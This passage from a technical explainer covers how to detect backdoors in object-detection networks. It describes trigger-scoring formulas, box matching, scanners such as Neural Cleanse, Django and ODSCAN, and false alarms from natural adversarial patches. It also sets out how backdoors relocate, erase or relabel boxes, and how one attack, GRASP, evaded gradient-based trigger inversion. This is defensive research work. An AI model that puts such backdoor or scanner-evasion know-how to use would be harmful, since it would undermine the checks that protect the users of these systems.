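The tester runs the detector on a clean image x, then on the same image with the patch t, using the same confidence and NMS thresholds both times. The next step is to pair up the boxes in the two lists. Some boxes from the clean image will have no partner (lost boxes), and neither will some from the patched image (new boxes). Each pair and each leftover box gets a value:

```
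matched pair:  w_c · C  +  w_d · D
lost box:      w_l · (its confidence without the patch)
new box:       w_n · (its confidence with the patch)

C = ½ · Σ_k |p_k − q_k|
D = distance between the two centres / diagonal of the original box,
    but never more than 1
```

C measures the change in class probabilities as ½ Σ_k |p_k − q_k|, where p_k is the probability of class k without the patch, q_k is the probability with it, and the sum includes the background class. If a patch lowers "car" from 0.90 to 0.05, raises "bus" from 0.02 to 0.87 and leaves the rest alone, C is ½ · (0.85 + 0.85) = 0.85. This formula requires all the class probabilities, so a tester who gets only one label and one confidence per box could instead set C to 1 when the label changes and to the change in confidence otherwise. Some detectors, such as YOLOv3, score each class separately, so the scores need not add up to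 1. For these, C could instead be the largest change in any single class's score.

Because C includes background, it also increases when an object nearly disappears. For example, if a trigger lowers the detector's confidence in a person from 0.75 to 0.20 and all of the lost probability goes to background, C is 0.55, even though the box would still pass a threshold of 0.05.

The penalties for lost and new boxes depend on confidence for a similar reason. With a threshold of 0.05, a box whose confidence falls from 0.051 to 0.049 drops out of the output. Under a flat penalty of 1, that would count as much as losing a pedestrian detected with near certainty.

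The tester then combines the values in each image, by averaging them or taking the largest, into raw(x, t). Two corrections follow:

```
excess(x, t) = raw(x, t) − average of raw(x, r) over random patches r
S(t)         = average of excess(x, t) over the test images
z            = (S(t) − mean of S on clean models)
               / (standard deviation of S on clean models)
```

The random patches have the same size as t and go in the same place. Any patch hides part of the image and may disturb predictions, so the tester wants to measure only the effect of t beyond that of the random patches. The comparison should cover the whole image, because a patch can change predictions far from it even in a detector without a backdoor. Doan and colleagues altered only the left side of a street image and made YOLOv5 miss bicycles on the right. They found that DETR was more susceptible to these distant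 effects than YOLOv5, so a baseline measured on one architecture may not suit another.

Random patches are still a weak comparison if the suspected trigger came from an optimiser, because optimisation can also find patches that fool clean detectors. Cheng and colleagues give an example from TrojAI in which a patch made a model with no backdoor misclassify one traffic sign as another in 60% of cases, which a random patch is unlikely to do. The patch apparently worked because the signs were similar and it covered part of one.

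This is why the last line of the formula compares S with its value on clean models. The tester should run the same search on each clean detector, with the same number of steps and patch size, and score the best patch found. Comparing an optimised patch on the suspect model with random patches on clean ones would make almost any detector look backdoored.

The clean detectors also need to resemble the suspect one in architecture and training data. For the architectures in TrojAI's thirteenth round, the tester may be able to use the clean models among the 128 training models that NIST publishes. Otherwise the tester may have to train some. With only ten clean detectors, the tester has no good way to set a threshold with a false alarm rate much below 10%. Using z doesn't solve this, because z is a poor guide to rare cases unless the scores on clean models follow a known distribution.

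### Matching the boxes

The formula takes for granted that the tester knows which box in one list corresponds to which box in the other. The obvious method is to pair boxes that overlap with an IoU of at least 0.5, whatever their labels. (If labels had to agree, a relabelled object would have no partner.)

This works for objects that stay where they are, but it fails when a box moves too far. If the trigger moves a 100-pixel-wide box 100 pixels to the right, the old and new boxes share no area, so they don't form a pair. The tester records one lost box and one new box. Since D is defined only for pairs, the displacement term contributes nothing, even though it was added to measure such moves.

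The tester can fix this with a second pass over the leftover boxes, pairing each lost box with the nearest new box of the same class within some limit, such as two box diagonals. The moved box then has a match and a value of D. However, this pass would also pair an erased car with a false car nearby. The two lists of boxes are the same whether the trigger moved one car's box or erased it and added a false one, so no matching rule can distinguish these cases from the output alone.

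Matching by IoU can also miss displacement in rows of similar objects. Suppose an aerial photograph shows ten cars parked side by side with no gaps, and a global trigger moves every box one width to the right. Nine of the new boxes land exactly on the old position of a neighbouring car, so IoU matching pairs them with D = 0 and leaves one lost box at the left end and one new box at the right. All ten boxes are wrong, but the tester records at least 80% of the scene as unchanged.

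Matching boxes by minimum total distance can also be ambiguous, because ten boxes moving one width each give the same total as nine staying still and one moving ten widths. It is easier to avoid the problem by using images with one or two well-separated objects of the class under test.

Detectors sometimes report an object under both its old and its new label, as Dunnett and colleagues found for many triggered objects. Both boxes overlap the original box, so the tester needs a rule for which one to match to it. Matching the one with the original label seems best. The object then counts as unchanged, with an extra box on top, which describes a partly failed misclassification better than a full label change would.

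#### Matching by candidate box

A tester with access to the candidate boxes might not need to match boxes between the clean and patched images. SSD always produces the same 8,732 candidates in the same order, so the tester can compare candidate 6,200, for example, with and without the patch. Each candidate also comes with its class probabilities.

A relocation often involves two candidates, one that loses the object's label and one that gains it, and each may barely move. Comparing each candidate with itself then gives two large values of C and a D near zero, so this method detects the attack but does not detect the displacement.

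Faster R-CNN ranks its proposals by score before passing them to the second stage, so proposal number 12 may cover a different region once the patch is added. DETR has a fixed set of output slots, but an object can switch from one slot to another between the clean and patched images.

*Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method for removing backdoors that analyses the class scores of whichever predictions the detector's training rule matches to the attacked object. If none match, the suggested fallback is to use the predictions that matched the object in the clean image. A Trojan score could borrow this fallback for objects that vanish, since those predictions will show the loss of confidence, but it wouldn't help find where a moved box went.

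### Measuring how far a box moved

Two simple measures of displacement are 1 − IoU and the distance between the box centres divided by the diagonal of the original box. D uses the second. For a box 100 pixels wide and 60 high, the diagonal is √(100² + 60²) ≈ 116.6 pixels. The table gives D without its upper limit.

| Movement of a 100×60 box | 1 − IoU | Scaled centre distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels sideways | 0.10 | 0.04 |
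| 25 pixels sideways | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 60 pixels down | 1 | 0.51 |
| 100 pixels sideways | 1 | 0.86 |
| 300 pixels sideways | 1 | 2.57 |

The value of 1 − IoU stops growing once the boxes no longer overlap. With the position term in *Threatening Patch Attacks on Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images*, the patch therefore pushes boxes away from their original positions only until the overlap is gone. This is enough for that attack, because a box that misses its object completely is already wrong.

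It might be enough for a Trojan score too. A box three widths away may not be stronger evidence of a backdoor than a box one width away. An unlimited distance is also risky, because a single wrong pairing across 1,000 pixels would contribute 8.6, about as much as ten relabelled objects. D therefore has a maximum of 1.

TrojAI's relocations move a box by its own size, which for this box gives a scaled distance of 0.86 sideways but only 0.51 up or down. The two attacks are equally successful, so there is no good reason to score one much lower. Scaled distance also doesn't measure changes in size. If the box shrinks to half its width and half its height around the same centre, D is 0 while 1 − IoU is 0.75.

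The measure 1 − IoU rises quickly for small movements, giving a 5-pixel wobble more than twice the value that scaled distance does. This matters if normal wobble is the main source of false alarms, although the baseline should remove much of that wobble. It seems sensible to record both measures and see which one better separates known clean models from backdoored ones.

### A worked example

In this example, the detector reports the same 100×60 box with a confidence of 0.90. The table gives each event's total before any baseline is applied, for three versions of the score. The first two give every term a weight of 1 and differ only in how they match boxes. The third triples the weight of displacement and halves the weights of lost and new boxes.

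| Event | Matching by IoU only, equal weights | With the second pass, equal weights | With the second pass, changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled, C = 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Moved 100 pixels sideways | 1.80 | 0.86 | 2.57 |
| Moved 25 pixels sideways | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Erased | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| New box added, confidence 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Moved 5 pixels by ordinary jitter | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

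With matching by IoU alone, the full-width move ranks first by a wide margin because it incurs two penalties of 0.90. When the second pass pairs the boxes, its score falls to 0.86 and it ranks below an erased object, even though the detector hasn't changed. With the other weights, the full-width move ranks first again, and even a quarter-width move outranks an erased object.

The ranking of attacks depends heavily on the weights, and no set is obviously correct. Weighting by harm would give a vanished pedestrian a large weight, but for finding backdoors it makes more sense to weight each effect by how rarely it happens on clean models. One way is to divide each term by its standard deviation on clean detectors shown patched images. If boxes on clean detectors rarely move more than a few pixels, a 25-pixel move is then very suspicious despite its small raw value.

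The baseline changes these scores only slightly. Suppose random patches shift this box by 5 pixels and have no other effect. With the second pass and equal weights, the full-width move scores 0.86 − 0.04 ≈ 0.81 (calculated from unrounded values), the quarter-width move scores 0.17 and the jitter scores 0.

Whether 0.17 is a lot depends on the clean models. If S averages 0.05 on them with a standard deviation of 0.04, the quarter-width move has a z of about 3 and the full-width move has a z of about 19. If the standard deviation is 0.08, the quarter-width move has a z of only 1.5, and a tester would probably ignore it. (These clean-model figures are made up for the example.)

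#### Averaging or taking the maximum

Real images often contain many boxes, so the tester has to combine their values. For example, a scene might contain 20 boxes, each 100×60 and reported with a confidence of 0.90, scored with equal weights.

| Effect of the patch | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 objects relabelled | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| All 20 boxes moved 25 pixels | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| All 20 boxes moved 8 pixels | 0.07 | 0.07 |
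| One object erased, the others unchanged | 0.045 | 0.90 |

Averaging over all objects in the scene ranks an erased object last, below a small, harmless-looking shift in box position, while taking the maximum ranks it first. A local trigger affects few objects, so its effect will nearly always look weak when averaged over a crowded scene.

The maximum has the opposite weakness, because a large chance change in one box is enough to make it high. If a harmless patch has a 2% chance of causing a large change in any given box, and the boxes behave independently, then an image with 20 boxes has a 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33% chance of at least one such change. Crowded images will therefore look suspicious just because they have more boxes. The random-patch baseline corrects for this on average, but the result is noisy.

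A compromise is to average the scores of the objects in each class and then take the maximum over classes. A trigger that hides every sheep then gets a high score even if the image is full of cars, while a single box that changes by chance among many cars does not produce a high score. For local triggers, the tester can place the patch on one object at a time and score that object separately, as Dunnett and colleagues do when they measure attack success.

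### Why ordinary localisation error needs a baseline

Even small box shifts can look serious in a standard evaluation. In *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations*, Borji (2022) treated the annotated boxes from COCO's validation images as a detector's predictions, which made them perfect by definition. He then moved each box one or two pixels in a random direction and recalculated average precision. He repeated the test with real predictions from Mask R-CNN, a detector derived from Faster R-CNN.

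| Measure | Annotated boxes, 1 pixel | Annotated boxes, 2 pixels | Mask R-CNN, 1 pixel | Mask R-CNN, 2 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP averaged over IoU thresholds 0.5 to 0.95 | −23.8% | −41.6% | −8.4% | −20.1% |
| Average precision at IoU 0.5 | −3.8% | −13.1% | −1.5% | −7.1% |
| Average precision at IoU 0.75 | −18.7% | −30.6% | −9.6% | −25.4% |

The real predictions suffer less from a one-pixel shift, probably because many of them were already too inaccurate to pass the strictest thresholds.

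Most of the damage is to small objects, which COCO defines as those under 32×32 pixels in area. For Mask R-CNN, a one-pixel shift lowers mAP by 23.1% on small objects, 5.85% on medium ones and 1.38% on large ones, because the same shift reduces IoU more for a smaller box. Moving a 20×20 box diagonally by one pixel leaves an IoU of 0.82, which fails three of COCO's ten thresholds, while a 200×200 box keeps an IoU of 0.98 and passes all of them.

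The same thing happens to D. A 5-pixel error gives 0.04 for the 100×60 box but 0.18 for a 20×20 box, close to the 0.21 from moving the larger box by a quarter of its width. Without a baseline, a tester who used aerial photographs full of tiny vehicles could easily mistake normal error for a backdoor. The baseline should therefore use the same images as the test of the suspected trigger, and preferably be calculated separately for small, medium and large objects.

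To set the baseline, the tester has to measure how far a harmless patch moves each detector's boxes. Borji didn't measure this, but he did measure how a given shift affects average precision. His results show that a fixed pixel threshold, such as "ignore anything below 5 pixels", would be too strict for some objects and too lax for others.

### Is the displacement term worth having?

A Trojan score may not need a displacement term to detect backdoors that move a box by its full width. A move that large looks like a disappearance plus an appearance, so a scanner that checks candidate boxes for class changes can find it without measuring distance. ODSCAN has no displacement term in its final test, but it caught all 15 TrojAI models with relocation backdoors. Relocation was the only one of the four TrojAI effects that it never missed.

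Fifteen models is a small sample, since a scanner that catches 82% of such models would still have about a 5% chance of catching 15 in a row. The more important limitation is that TrojAI's relocations are all full-size moves, so the result doesn't cover shorter ones.

A box moved by a quarter of its width has an IoU of 0.6, so it still counts as correct at the usual threshold. The label is right, the confidence may be unchanged, and the tester's list has no lost or new boxes, so D is the only term in the score that changes.

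The candidate boxes may not change class either. Under SSD's training rule, a default box that sits exactly on an object still counts as containing it when the annotated position shifts sideways by less than a third of the object's width. The detector can therefore learn such a shift by changing that box's offsets while keeping its class the same. Beyond a third, the default box at the old position normally becomes background, and the move starts to involve the class changes that ODSCAN relies on. Real default boxes rarely line up exactly with objects, so the transition is likely to be gradual.

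Matching by candidate identity is more useful for short moves. If the same candidate stays active and only its offsets change, the tester can read the shift directly from those offsets. For a default box 100 pixels wide, a horizontal move of 25 pixels changes the horizontal offset t_x by 0.25.

*Phantom* comes closest to testing partial moves. It includes a backdoor that shifts the victim's box to the right, with the new position still overlapping the old one. Both boxes have the victim's label, and the attack relies on the shifted box having higher confidence, so that NMS keeps it and drops the original. Across four versions of YOLO, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 78.5% and 83.1% on COCO and between 92.8% and 94.8% on PASCAL VOC. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, mAP was at most 0.6 points below the clean model's.

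*Phantom* is evidence that detectors can learn to misplace a box without moving it clear of the object, but it gives less evidence about how small the move can be. The method depends on NMS, so it doesn't work on detectors without it, such as DETR. The original candidate only needs to drop in the ranking, so a scanner that checks whether it becomes background might find nothing.

In *OOBA*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also describe a backdoor that offsets boxes, in aerial images. They argue that the extra background inside an offset box helps the detector learn backdoors on tiny objects. Borji's results suggest that normal error is highest for these objects, so a real shift would be hard to tell from noise. *ODPure* (2026), which describes a defence for detectors, omits relocation and lists only misclassification, disappearance and generation as the attacks to consider.

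No one seems to have published a measurement of how well any scanner finds relocations of a quarter of the box's width or less. How much they matter depends on what the boxes are for. They won't affect a system that counts cars. But if a system uses the box to estimate a car's position on the road, a shift of a quarter of the car's width is roughly 45 centimetres, which could affect whether the system places the car in the next lane.

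A tester with a suspected trigger can check for small box displacements without computing the full score. If average precision stays about the same with the patch at an IoU of 0.5 but falls sharply at 0.75, the boxes have probably shifted or changed size. Borji's figures show the same pattern for random two-pixel shifts, with drops of 7.1% at 0.5 and 25.4% at 0.75, so the tester again needs random patches as a control.

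The direction of the shifts is probably more informative. Ordinary jitter should point in different directions for different objects, while TrojAI's relocation triggers move a box in one chosen direction. The tester can average the movements as vectors and then measure the length of the average. With 100 objects and independent jitter of about 5 pixels in random directions, that length is about half a pixel. A backdoor that moves every box 10 pixels to the right gives an average of 10 pixels. On a 100×60 box, such a shift is only twice the size of the jitter when D measures each box separately, but about 20 times the size after averaging. Averaging fails if the backdoor varies the direction from object to object. A patch that always sits on the same side of an object might also push a clean detector's boxes in a consistent direction, so the tester should subtract the average movement under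 random patches in the same place.

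## Why scanners built for image classifiers fail on detectors

A buyer needs to find a suspected trigger before scoring it. Trigger inversion, which searches for a trigger by optimisation, was a standard method for image classifiers before anyone tried it on detectors. The first adaptations did little better than guessing. Cheng and colleagues applied four such scanners to TrojAI's detectors, about half of which were clean, and the scanners classified only 56% to 62% of them correctly, even with each scanner's threshold set to give its best accuracy.

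### Trigger inversion on a classifier

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the version that many later scanners build on. Its example of a backdoor is a face recognition model that identifies anyone as Bill Gates when a certain symbol is in the picture.

Neural Cleanse describes a possible trigger with two grids of numbers. The pattern p holds the trigger's colours, and the mask m holds a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Stamping the trigger on an image x gives

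```
x' = (1 − m) · x + m · p
```

Where m is 0 the original pixel stays, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. The scanner picks a target class y_t and adjusts m and p by gradient descent to reduce

```
loss = L(f(x'), y_t) + β · Σ m
```

f is the classifier, and L is the negative log of the probability f gives the target class, averaged over the clean images. The second term is β times the sum of the mask's values, so a patch that fully covers 10×10 pixels adds 100β to the loss. At each step, the gradient measures how a small change to each value in m and p would affect the loss.

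This search can nearly always find a trigger, because a mask that covers the whole image lets the pattern be a picture of the target class. The evidence for a backdoor is therefore the trigger's size. Making a clean classifier assign any image to a given class should take a large change, but a small patch should be enough for the target class of a backdoored one. The scanner repeats the search for every class and looks for one with an unusually small mask. If nine out of ten classes need masks whose values each sum to about 2,000, and the tenth needs a mask that sums to only 80, the tenth is probably the target of a backdoor.

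One search per target class is enough if the trigger works on every kind of object. If it works on only one victim class, the scanner has to search each ordered pair of victim and target, which for 80 classes means 80 × 79 = 6,320 searches. It can also take several rounds of optimisation for the true target's mask to become smaller than the others. Reese and colleagues show a TrojAI classifier in which that mask was larger than many others until the fifth round.

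The other three scanners that Cheng and colleagues adapted are variations on this method. Tabor adds penalties for scattered triggers, Pixel represents the pattern differently, and ABS first looks for suspicious neurons and uses them to guide the search.

Some of the difficulties with scanning detectors come from the boxes. The filters block gradients, the trigger can move a box to many places, and the loss no longer measures success. Scanners for classifiers also face long running times, triggers that must be nearly exact, and patches that fool clean models.

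### Gradients stop at the filters

Gradient descent needs an output that changes a little when the image changes a little. A detector's list of predicted boxes doesn't, because it omits any box whose confidence is below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and a patch raises the confidence of a false "car" box from 0.020 to 0.021. The patch has improved, but the list is the same, so the gradient is zero. The box appears only when its confidence reaches 0.05.

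NMS hides boxes in a similar way. In the photograph of the bear, it drops a box with confidence 0.73 because it overlaps a box with confidence 0.92. An optimiser used to make the bear disappear would get a gradient only from the 0.92 box. Once that box's confidence fell below 0.73, NMS would keep the other box instead, and the detector would still report a bear.

A classifier, like a detector, ends in a discrete step, since it reports only the class with the highest probability. Neural Cleanse avoids this step by working with the probabilities, which adds no difficulty because each image has only one set. Cheng and colleagues avoid a detector's filters in the same way, by optimising on the candidate boxes. But SSD produces 8,732 candidate boxes per image, so the scanner has to work out which of them the trigger is supposed to change.

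### How many places there are to look

A box in a 300×300 image has a left and a right edge, which lie on two of the 301 vertical lines between and around the pixels. There are 301 × 300 / 2 = 45,150 ways to choose them, and the same number for the top and bottom edges. The number of possible boxes is therefore

```
B = 45,150² ≈ 2 × 10⁹
```

Cheng and colleagues count N × B × B discrete choices in a search for a trigger: N target classes, B places to put the trigger and B boxes that the trigger might make the detector report. They leave out the trigger's appearance, which gradient descent can handle, and the victim class, because a photograph usually contains only a few kinds of object. With COCO's 80 classes, the product is about 3 × 10²⁰.

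The only effect that needs all three factors in full is an appearance attack whose false box can be anywhere. The following table gives the count for each effect.

| Effect | Target classes to try | Trigger positions | Destination boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | N | B | 1, the victim's own box |
| Disappearance | 1, background | B | none |
| Appearance | N | B | 1 if the box is on the trigger, otherwise up to B |
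| Relocation | 1, the victim's own class | B | up to B |

A scanner doesn't know which effect to expect, so it has to allow for all of them.

The figure of 3 × 10²⁰ is a generous upper limit. Triggers are usually small, and an 18×18-pixel square fits into a 300×300 image in only 283² ≈ 80,000 positions. SSD can report at most 8,732 candidates per image. These two limits reduce the count to 80 × 80,000 × 8,732, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁰. At one second per combination, the search would take almost 1,800 years.

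Classifiers have no destination box. Neural Cleanse also doesn't need to try trigger positions one by one, because its mask spans the whole image and gradient descent can find the position. This search works less well for detectors because objects are in different places in different images, so a patch at fixed coordinates may cover the victim object in one image and empty road in the next. If the trigger is local, the scanner has to place it relative to the object.

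### Where the 50 hours go

Neural Cleanse, Tabor and Pixel averaged about 50 hours per model in Cheng and colleagues' tests. TrojAI's tenth round, the first on object detection, allowed 10 minutes, so these scanners were about 300 times too slow. The thirteenth round allowed 30 minutes.

The running times of these adapted scanners depend mostly on the number of class pairs. Cheng and colleagues blame the size of the search space, but the scanners tried far fewer than 10¹⁰ combinations. The table gives the times for Neural Cleanse, with pair counts that assume it tried every ordered pair of object classes.

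| Training data | Classes | Pairs | SSD | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOTA (aerial photographs) | 18 | 306 | 2.2 hours | 12.7 hours |
| Synthetic traffic signs | 32 | 992 | 8.2 hours | 40.6 hours |
| COCO | 80 | 6,320 | 119.7 hours | 166.7 hours |

Scanning works out at 26 to 68 seconds per class pair for SSD and 95 to 149 seconds for Faster R-CNN. A classifier with 80 classes has just as many pairs, so localisation explains only part of the scanning time. Each search is probably slower on a detector because the network is larger and every image produces thousands of outputs.

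Cheng and colleagues report that ABS took about 8 minutes (0.14 hours) per model, because it narrows the search before it starts optimising, but it judged only 61% of the models correctly. Reese and colleagues list ABS among the scanners that took 50 hours, which doesn't match Cheng and colleagues' timings.

In *Django*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues test more directly whether time is the main problem. They gave Neural Cleanse, Pixel and Tabor a short list of likely class pairs, which cut the scans to between 5 and 48 minutes. This made the three scanners usable within a time limit, but they were still unreliable, with average ROC-AUCs of only 0.62 to 0.65 across six combinations of dataset and architecture.

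### The loss stops tracking success

The simplest way to adapt Neural Cleanse is to treat every candidate box near the victim as if it were a separate image. Shen and colleagues write the loss for this version as an average over all candidates whose IoU with the object's true box is at least 0.5:

```
loss = average over nearby boxes k of [ −log p_k(y_t) ] + β · Σ m
```

where p_k(y_t) is the probability that box k gives to the target class.

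In a classifier, this kind of loss falls as the attack success rate (ASR) rises. Shen and colleagues plotted both for two backdoored TrojAI detectors and found no such link. On a Faster R-CNN model with a disappearance backdoor, the loss was 0.1 or less while the ASR was 0%. On a model with a misclassification backdoor, the loss stayed above 10 and decreased only slightly, while the ASR remained low or fell.

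To find out why scanners built for image classifiers fail on detectors, one study stamped the real triggers on images and examined the nearby candidate boxes. On one model with a misclassification backdoor, only about 10 of the 84 boxes around the victim object responded. The rest gained an average of 10⁻¹⁰ or less in target-class probability. On another model with a disappearance backdoor, 85% of the nearby boxes already had a high background score before the trigger was added, and the trigger changed only the other 15%.

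A small calculation shows how these proportions break the loss. Suppose all 84 boxes start with a target-class probability of 10⁻¹⁰, which gives a loss of 23.0. The scanner then finds the perfect trigger, which raises 10 of the boxes to 0.9 and leaves the other 74 alone. The attack now works, since one confident box of the target class is enough, but the loss is still

```
(10 × 0.105 + 74 × 23.03) / 84 ≈ 20.3
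```

The gradient also misleads the search. For each box, the derivative of −log p with respect to the target class's raw score is p − 1. This is close to −1 for a box that hasn't responded, where p is near 0, but only −0.1 once p reaches 0.9. The 74 boxes that the backdoor doesn't affect therefore dominate the direction of the search.

Disappearance has the opposite problem, because the attack fails if even one box survives. Suppose that of 100 nearby boxes, 85 have a background probability of 0.99 and 15 have 0.60. The average loss is only about 0.085, which looks like success. But each of the 15 may still give the object a probability of up to 0.40, far above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the detector still reports it. The other 85 boxes are already classified as background with high confidence and contribute almost no gradient, so the average gradient is small even though the attack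 hasn't worked.

The percentages come from one model for each effect, so other detectors may differ. SSD's training rule may explain why few boxes respond. It compares objects with default boxes in their original positions, while Shen and colleagues count boxes after the network has moved them. Many boxes that end up near an object probably started too far away to match it, so the network learned to classify them as background. The boxes that matter are then mainly the minority that would detect the object anyway.

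A classifier gives one output per image, and a working trigger changes that output, so scanners for classifiers largely avoid having to find which outputs respond to the trigger. A detector can output many boxes per image, and the scanner has to find the ones that respond while it searches for the trigger. Django and ODSCAN both do this by giving some boxes more weight than others.

### Triggers that have to be nearly exact

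When trigger inversion succeeds on a classifier, the patch it finds may look quite unlike the attacker's trigger but still work, because the network's inner layers respond similarly to both. Cheng and colleagues tested whether the same is true of a TrojAI detector that reports a false object wherever a certain grey triangle appears. They gave Neural Cleanse the triangle's position and size as well as the target class, so it only had to find the pattern. The resulting patch didn't look like the triangle, and its attack success rate was very low.

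Attackers can train a backdoor to respond only to a precise trigger, which Cheng and colleagues call trigger specificity. TrojAI did this by setting conditions on the trigger's colour and shape. Gradient descent then has little signal to guide its search. If the trigger is a triangle, for example, a half-correct triangle has no more effect than no triangle at all.

A result from TrojAI's work on other models supports this explanation. Reese and colleagues report that a backdoored model's output often changes slowly around an image with the trigger, which makes the trigger easy to find by following gradients. Researchers in the programme then built GRASP, an attack that alters this rate of change, and it evaded gradient-based inversion.

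Some triggers that TrojAI planted in classifiers also worked only in one colour or position, so specificity is not unique to detectors. Cheng and colleagues argue that detectors are harder in this respect because their training combines losses for labels and boxes, and the optimiser faces a more uneven surface. They also point out that most attacks on detectors use patches, which suit this kind of training. Both arguments are plausible, but the grey triangle is only one case and doesn't show how much harder detectors are.

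Specificity also weakens the evidence when a scanner does find a trigger. Even the improved method of Cheng and colleagues often recovers triggers with an attack success rate of only 50% to 70%. Clean detectors produce similar patches, so a buyer can't treat such a patch as proof of a backdoor.

### Patches that fool clean detectors

Patches can also fool detectors that have no backdoor, like the one that turned one traffic sign into another in 60% of cases. Cheng and colleagues call such patterns natural adversarial patches and report that many have an attack success rate (ASR) above 50%. On TrojAI's training models, the triggers their scanner reconstructed had an average ASR of about 0.85 on backdoored detectors and 0.42 on clean ones. Despite the gap between these averages, individual models overlap, so no ASR threshold cleanly separates backdoored detectors from clean ones.

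Testing for a small mask doesn't solve this either, because a natural patch can be small too. On Faster R-CNN models trained on aerial photographs, the adapted Neural Cleanse flagged every backdoored model and 75% of the clean ones. That false alarm rate makes the scanner of little use to a buyer, though natural patches may not be the only cause.

#### Natural Trojans

A clean model can also learn a shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and a scanner may mistake this for a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural Trojans", though in part of their report they prefer "natural vulnerabilities" because nobody planted them.

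To find clean models that might have a natural vulnerability, TrojAI's evaluators looked for those that at least half of the teams had misjudged. In the tenth round, this was true of 8 of the 72 clean detectors, or 11%. That share was not unusual, since it ranged from 1% to 14% in the other rounds up to the twelfth. Being misjudged doesn't prove that a model has a natural vulnerability, and the evaluators call these models only candidates.

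They then tested for natural patches directly, using traffic-sign classifiers from the eleventh round. They optimised patches of three sizes and put them either on the sign or in the background.

- Large background patches had a consistently high ASR, apparently because the classifier treated the patch as the main sign in the picture.
- Small background patches usually had an ASR below 20%.
- Small patches on the sign, which most resembled TrojAI's planted triggers, did better than small background patches on average.
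- Small patches showing random noise or an unfamiliar sign almost always stayed below 10%, so the effect depended on optimising the pattern.

Some small patches on backdoored models had an attack success rate above 80%, but many of these were rediscoveries of the attacker's trigger. Among the patches above 80% whose source class had a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong label as that trigger. Once the evaluators removed the rediscovered triggers, clean and backdoored models looked similar. They concluded that natural patches are weaker than planted triggers, which worked almost every time, and that natural vulnerabilities had probably not distorted TrojAI's results.

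That conclusion is reassuring for classifiers but may not hold for detectors. Cheng and colleagues' scanner often recovers only a weakened version of the planted trigger, which differs less from a natural patch than the original trigger does.

#### Does robust training help?

One possible remedy is adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately altered images so that small changes affect it less. TrojAI's organisers used it to make their models more robust. Reese and colleagues describe natural triggers as common in an early round of classifiers trained without it. Ex-Ray, which discards triggers that match ordinary differences between two classes, improved the accuracy of ABS by 17% to 41%, so natural triggers must have caused many of ABS's errors.

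The clean models that most teams misjudged tended to have had more adversarial training than other clean models. In the fourth round, which used classifiers, the strength of this training was the only setting that clearly distinguished the misjudged models. The evaluators found only a correlation, and it didn't hold in every round. Still, buyers can't assume that a robustly trained model will be easier to scan.

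A scanner that reports a backdoor because of a natural patch is wrong, but the patch may still reveal a real weakness. If a sticker makes a detector misread 60% of signs of one type, an attacker could use it even if nobody planted the weakness. Cheng and colleagues consider the practical risk limited, because an attack on a self-driving car may have to fool the detector continuously. A system that acts on single images, such as software that reads one photograph at a gate, would not have that protection.

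## Scanning by reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion becomes practical on detectors once the scanner tries fewer class pairs and optimises on the candidate boxes that a trigger can change, rather than on the filtered output. Django (2023) and ODSCAN (2024), built by largely the same team at Purdue University, both work this way. They need the detector's weights and a few clean images per class (10 for Django, 20 for ODSCAN).

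### Django: choosing the class pairs

Django starts with a check that takes little compute and discards most of the possible pairs of victim and target class. The check relies on what Shen and colleagues call backdoor leakage, which means that a backdoored detector tends to give victim objects some probability of being the target class even when the image contains no trigger. During poisoning, the network trains on victim objects that carry the target label and differ from ordinary ones only by a small patch, so the two classes end up close together.

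1. Run the detector on clean images of one class, for example pizza.
2. For each box, list the five classes with the highest probability.
3. For every other class, calculate the share of boxes that have it on their list.
4. Keep the pair if that share is at least 0.5, then repeat for the next class.

If "giraffe" is among the top five classes for 60 out of 100 boxes on pizza photographs, the scanner keeps the pair pizza–giraffe. It will also keep some pairs with no backdoor, since similar classes often appear in each other's top five. These only add scanning time, because the next stage tests every remaining pair. Discarding the true pair is worse, because the scanner then never searches for the trigger that links those two classes.

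| Dataset | Pairs before the check | Average number of pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic traffic signs | 2,602 (average) | 47 |
| DOTA (aerial photographs) | 306 | 51 |
| COCO | 6,320 | 93 |

On each dataset, the pairs kept included the true pair for more than 88% of the backdoored models. Faster R-CNN needed about 200 pairs to reach a high rate, while SSD and DETR needed fewer than 100. Shen and colleagues suggest that the leakage is weaker in Faster R-CNN because of its two-stage training.

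### Django: weighting the boxes

For each remaining pair, Django searches for a patch with a mask and a pattern, as Neural Cleanse does. The difference is in the loss. A plain average over the boxes near the object fails because most of those boxes never respond to the trigger, so Django gives each box its own weight. Shen and colleagues call the result the Gaussian focus loss. For candidate box k it is

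```
loss_k = − IoU_k · φ(p_k) · log p_k

φ(p) = 1 / (σ√(2π)) · exp( −(p − μ)² / (2σ²) )
```

where p_k is the probability of the target class and IoU_k is the box's overlap with the object's true box. The function φ is a bell curve with its peak at μ and a width set by σ. (The published formula applies the curve to a power of p_k. That power is 1 here for simplicity.)

The name refers to focal loss, a common training loss for detectors that gives extra weight to the boxes a network gets most wrong. Django instead gives more weight to boxes that are easy to flip, since a misclassification needs only one confident box of the target class. It also reduces the weight of boxes that have already flipped, because optimising them further gains little.

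Django starts with μ = 0.1 and σ = 2, and adjusts both along with the patch during the search. With σ = 2 the curve is almost flat between 0 and 1, so every box counts about equally at first. Later σ shrinks and μ rises, which shifts the weight to boxes that have begun to respond.

The table shows how much three boxes with the same overlap each contribute to the total gradient, calculated as the box's weight times 1 − p. The patch has hardly affected box A, has nearly flipped box B and has already flipped box C. The "later" column uses illustrative values of μ = 0.3 and σ = 0.1.

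| Box | Target-class probability | Plain average | Django at the start | Django later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 56% | 56% | 2% |
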